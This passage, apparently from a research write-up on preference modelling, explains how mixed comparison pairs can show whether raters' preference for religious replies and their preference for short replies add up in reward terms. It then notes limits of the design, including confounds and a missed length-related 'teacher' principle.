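The mixed pairs show how a rater chooses when the value and the style conflict. Suppose a rater picks the religious reply in 80% of value pairs and the short reply in 70% of length pairs. These rates correspond to reward differences of 1.39 and 0.85. If the two preferences add, the rater should prefer a long religious reply to a short secular one 63% of the time, because σ(1.39 − 0.85) ≈ 0.63. A much lower rate would suggest that the preference for religious replies weakens when it conflicts with the preference for short ones.

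Even a latent that passed every test might reflect some quality of the religious replies that the readers hadn't noticed. Repeating the study with replies from a different language model would help rule this out.

The design would also miss a principle like the teacher's, because it treats any preference about length as style. Detecting that principle would require pairs designed to test it, such as pairs drawn from replies that guide the student and replies that give the answer, with long and short versions of each kind matched in length.
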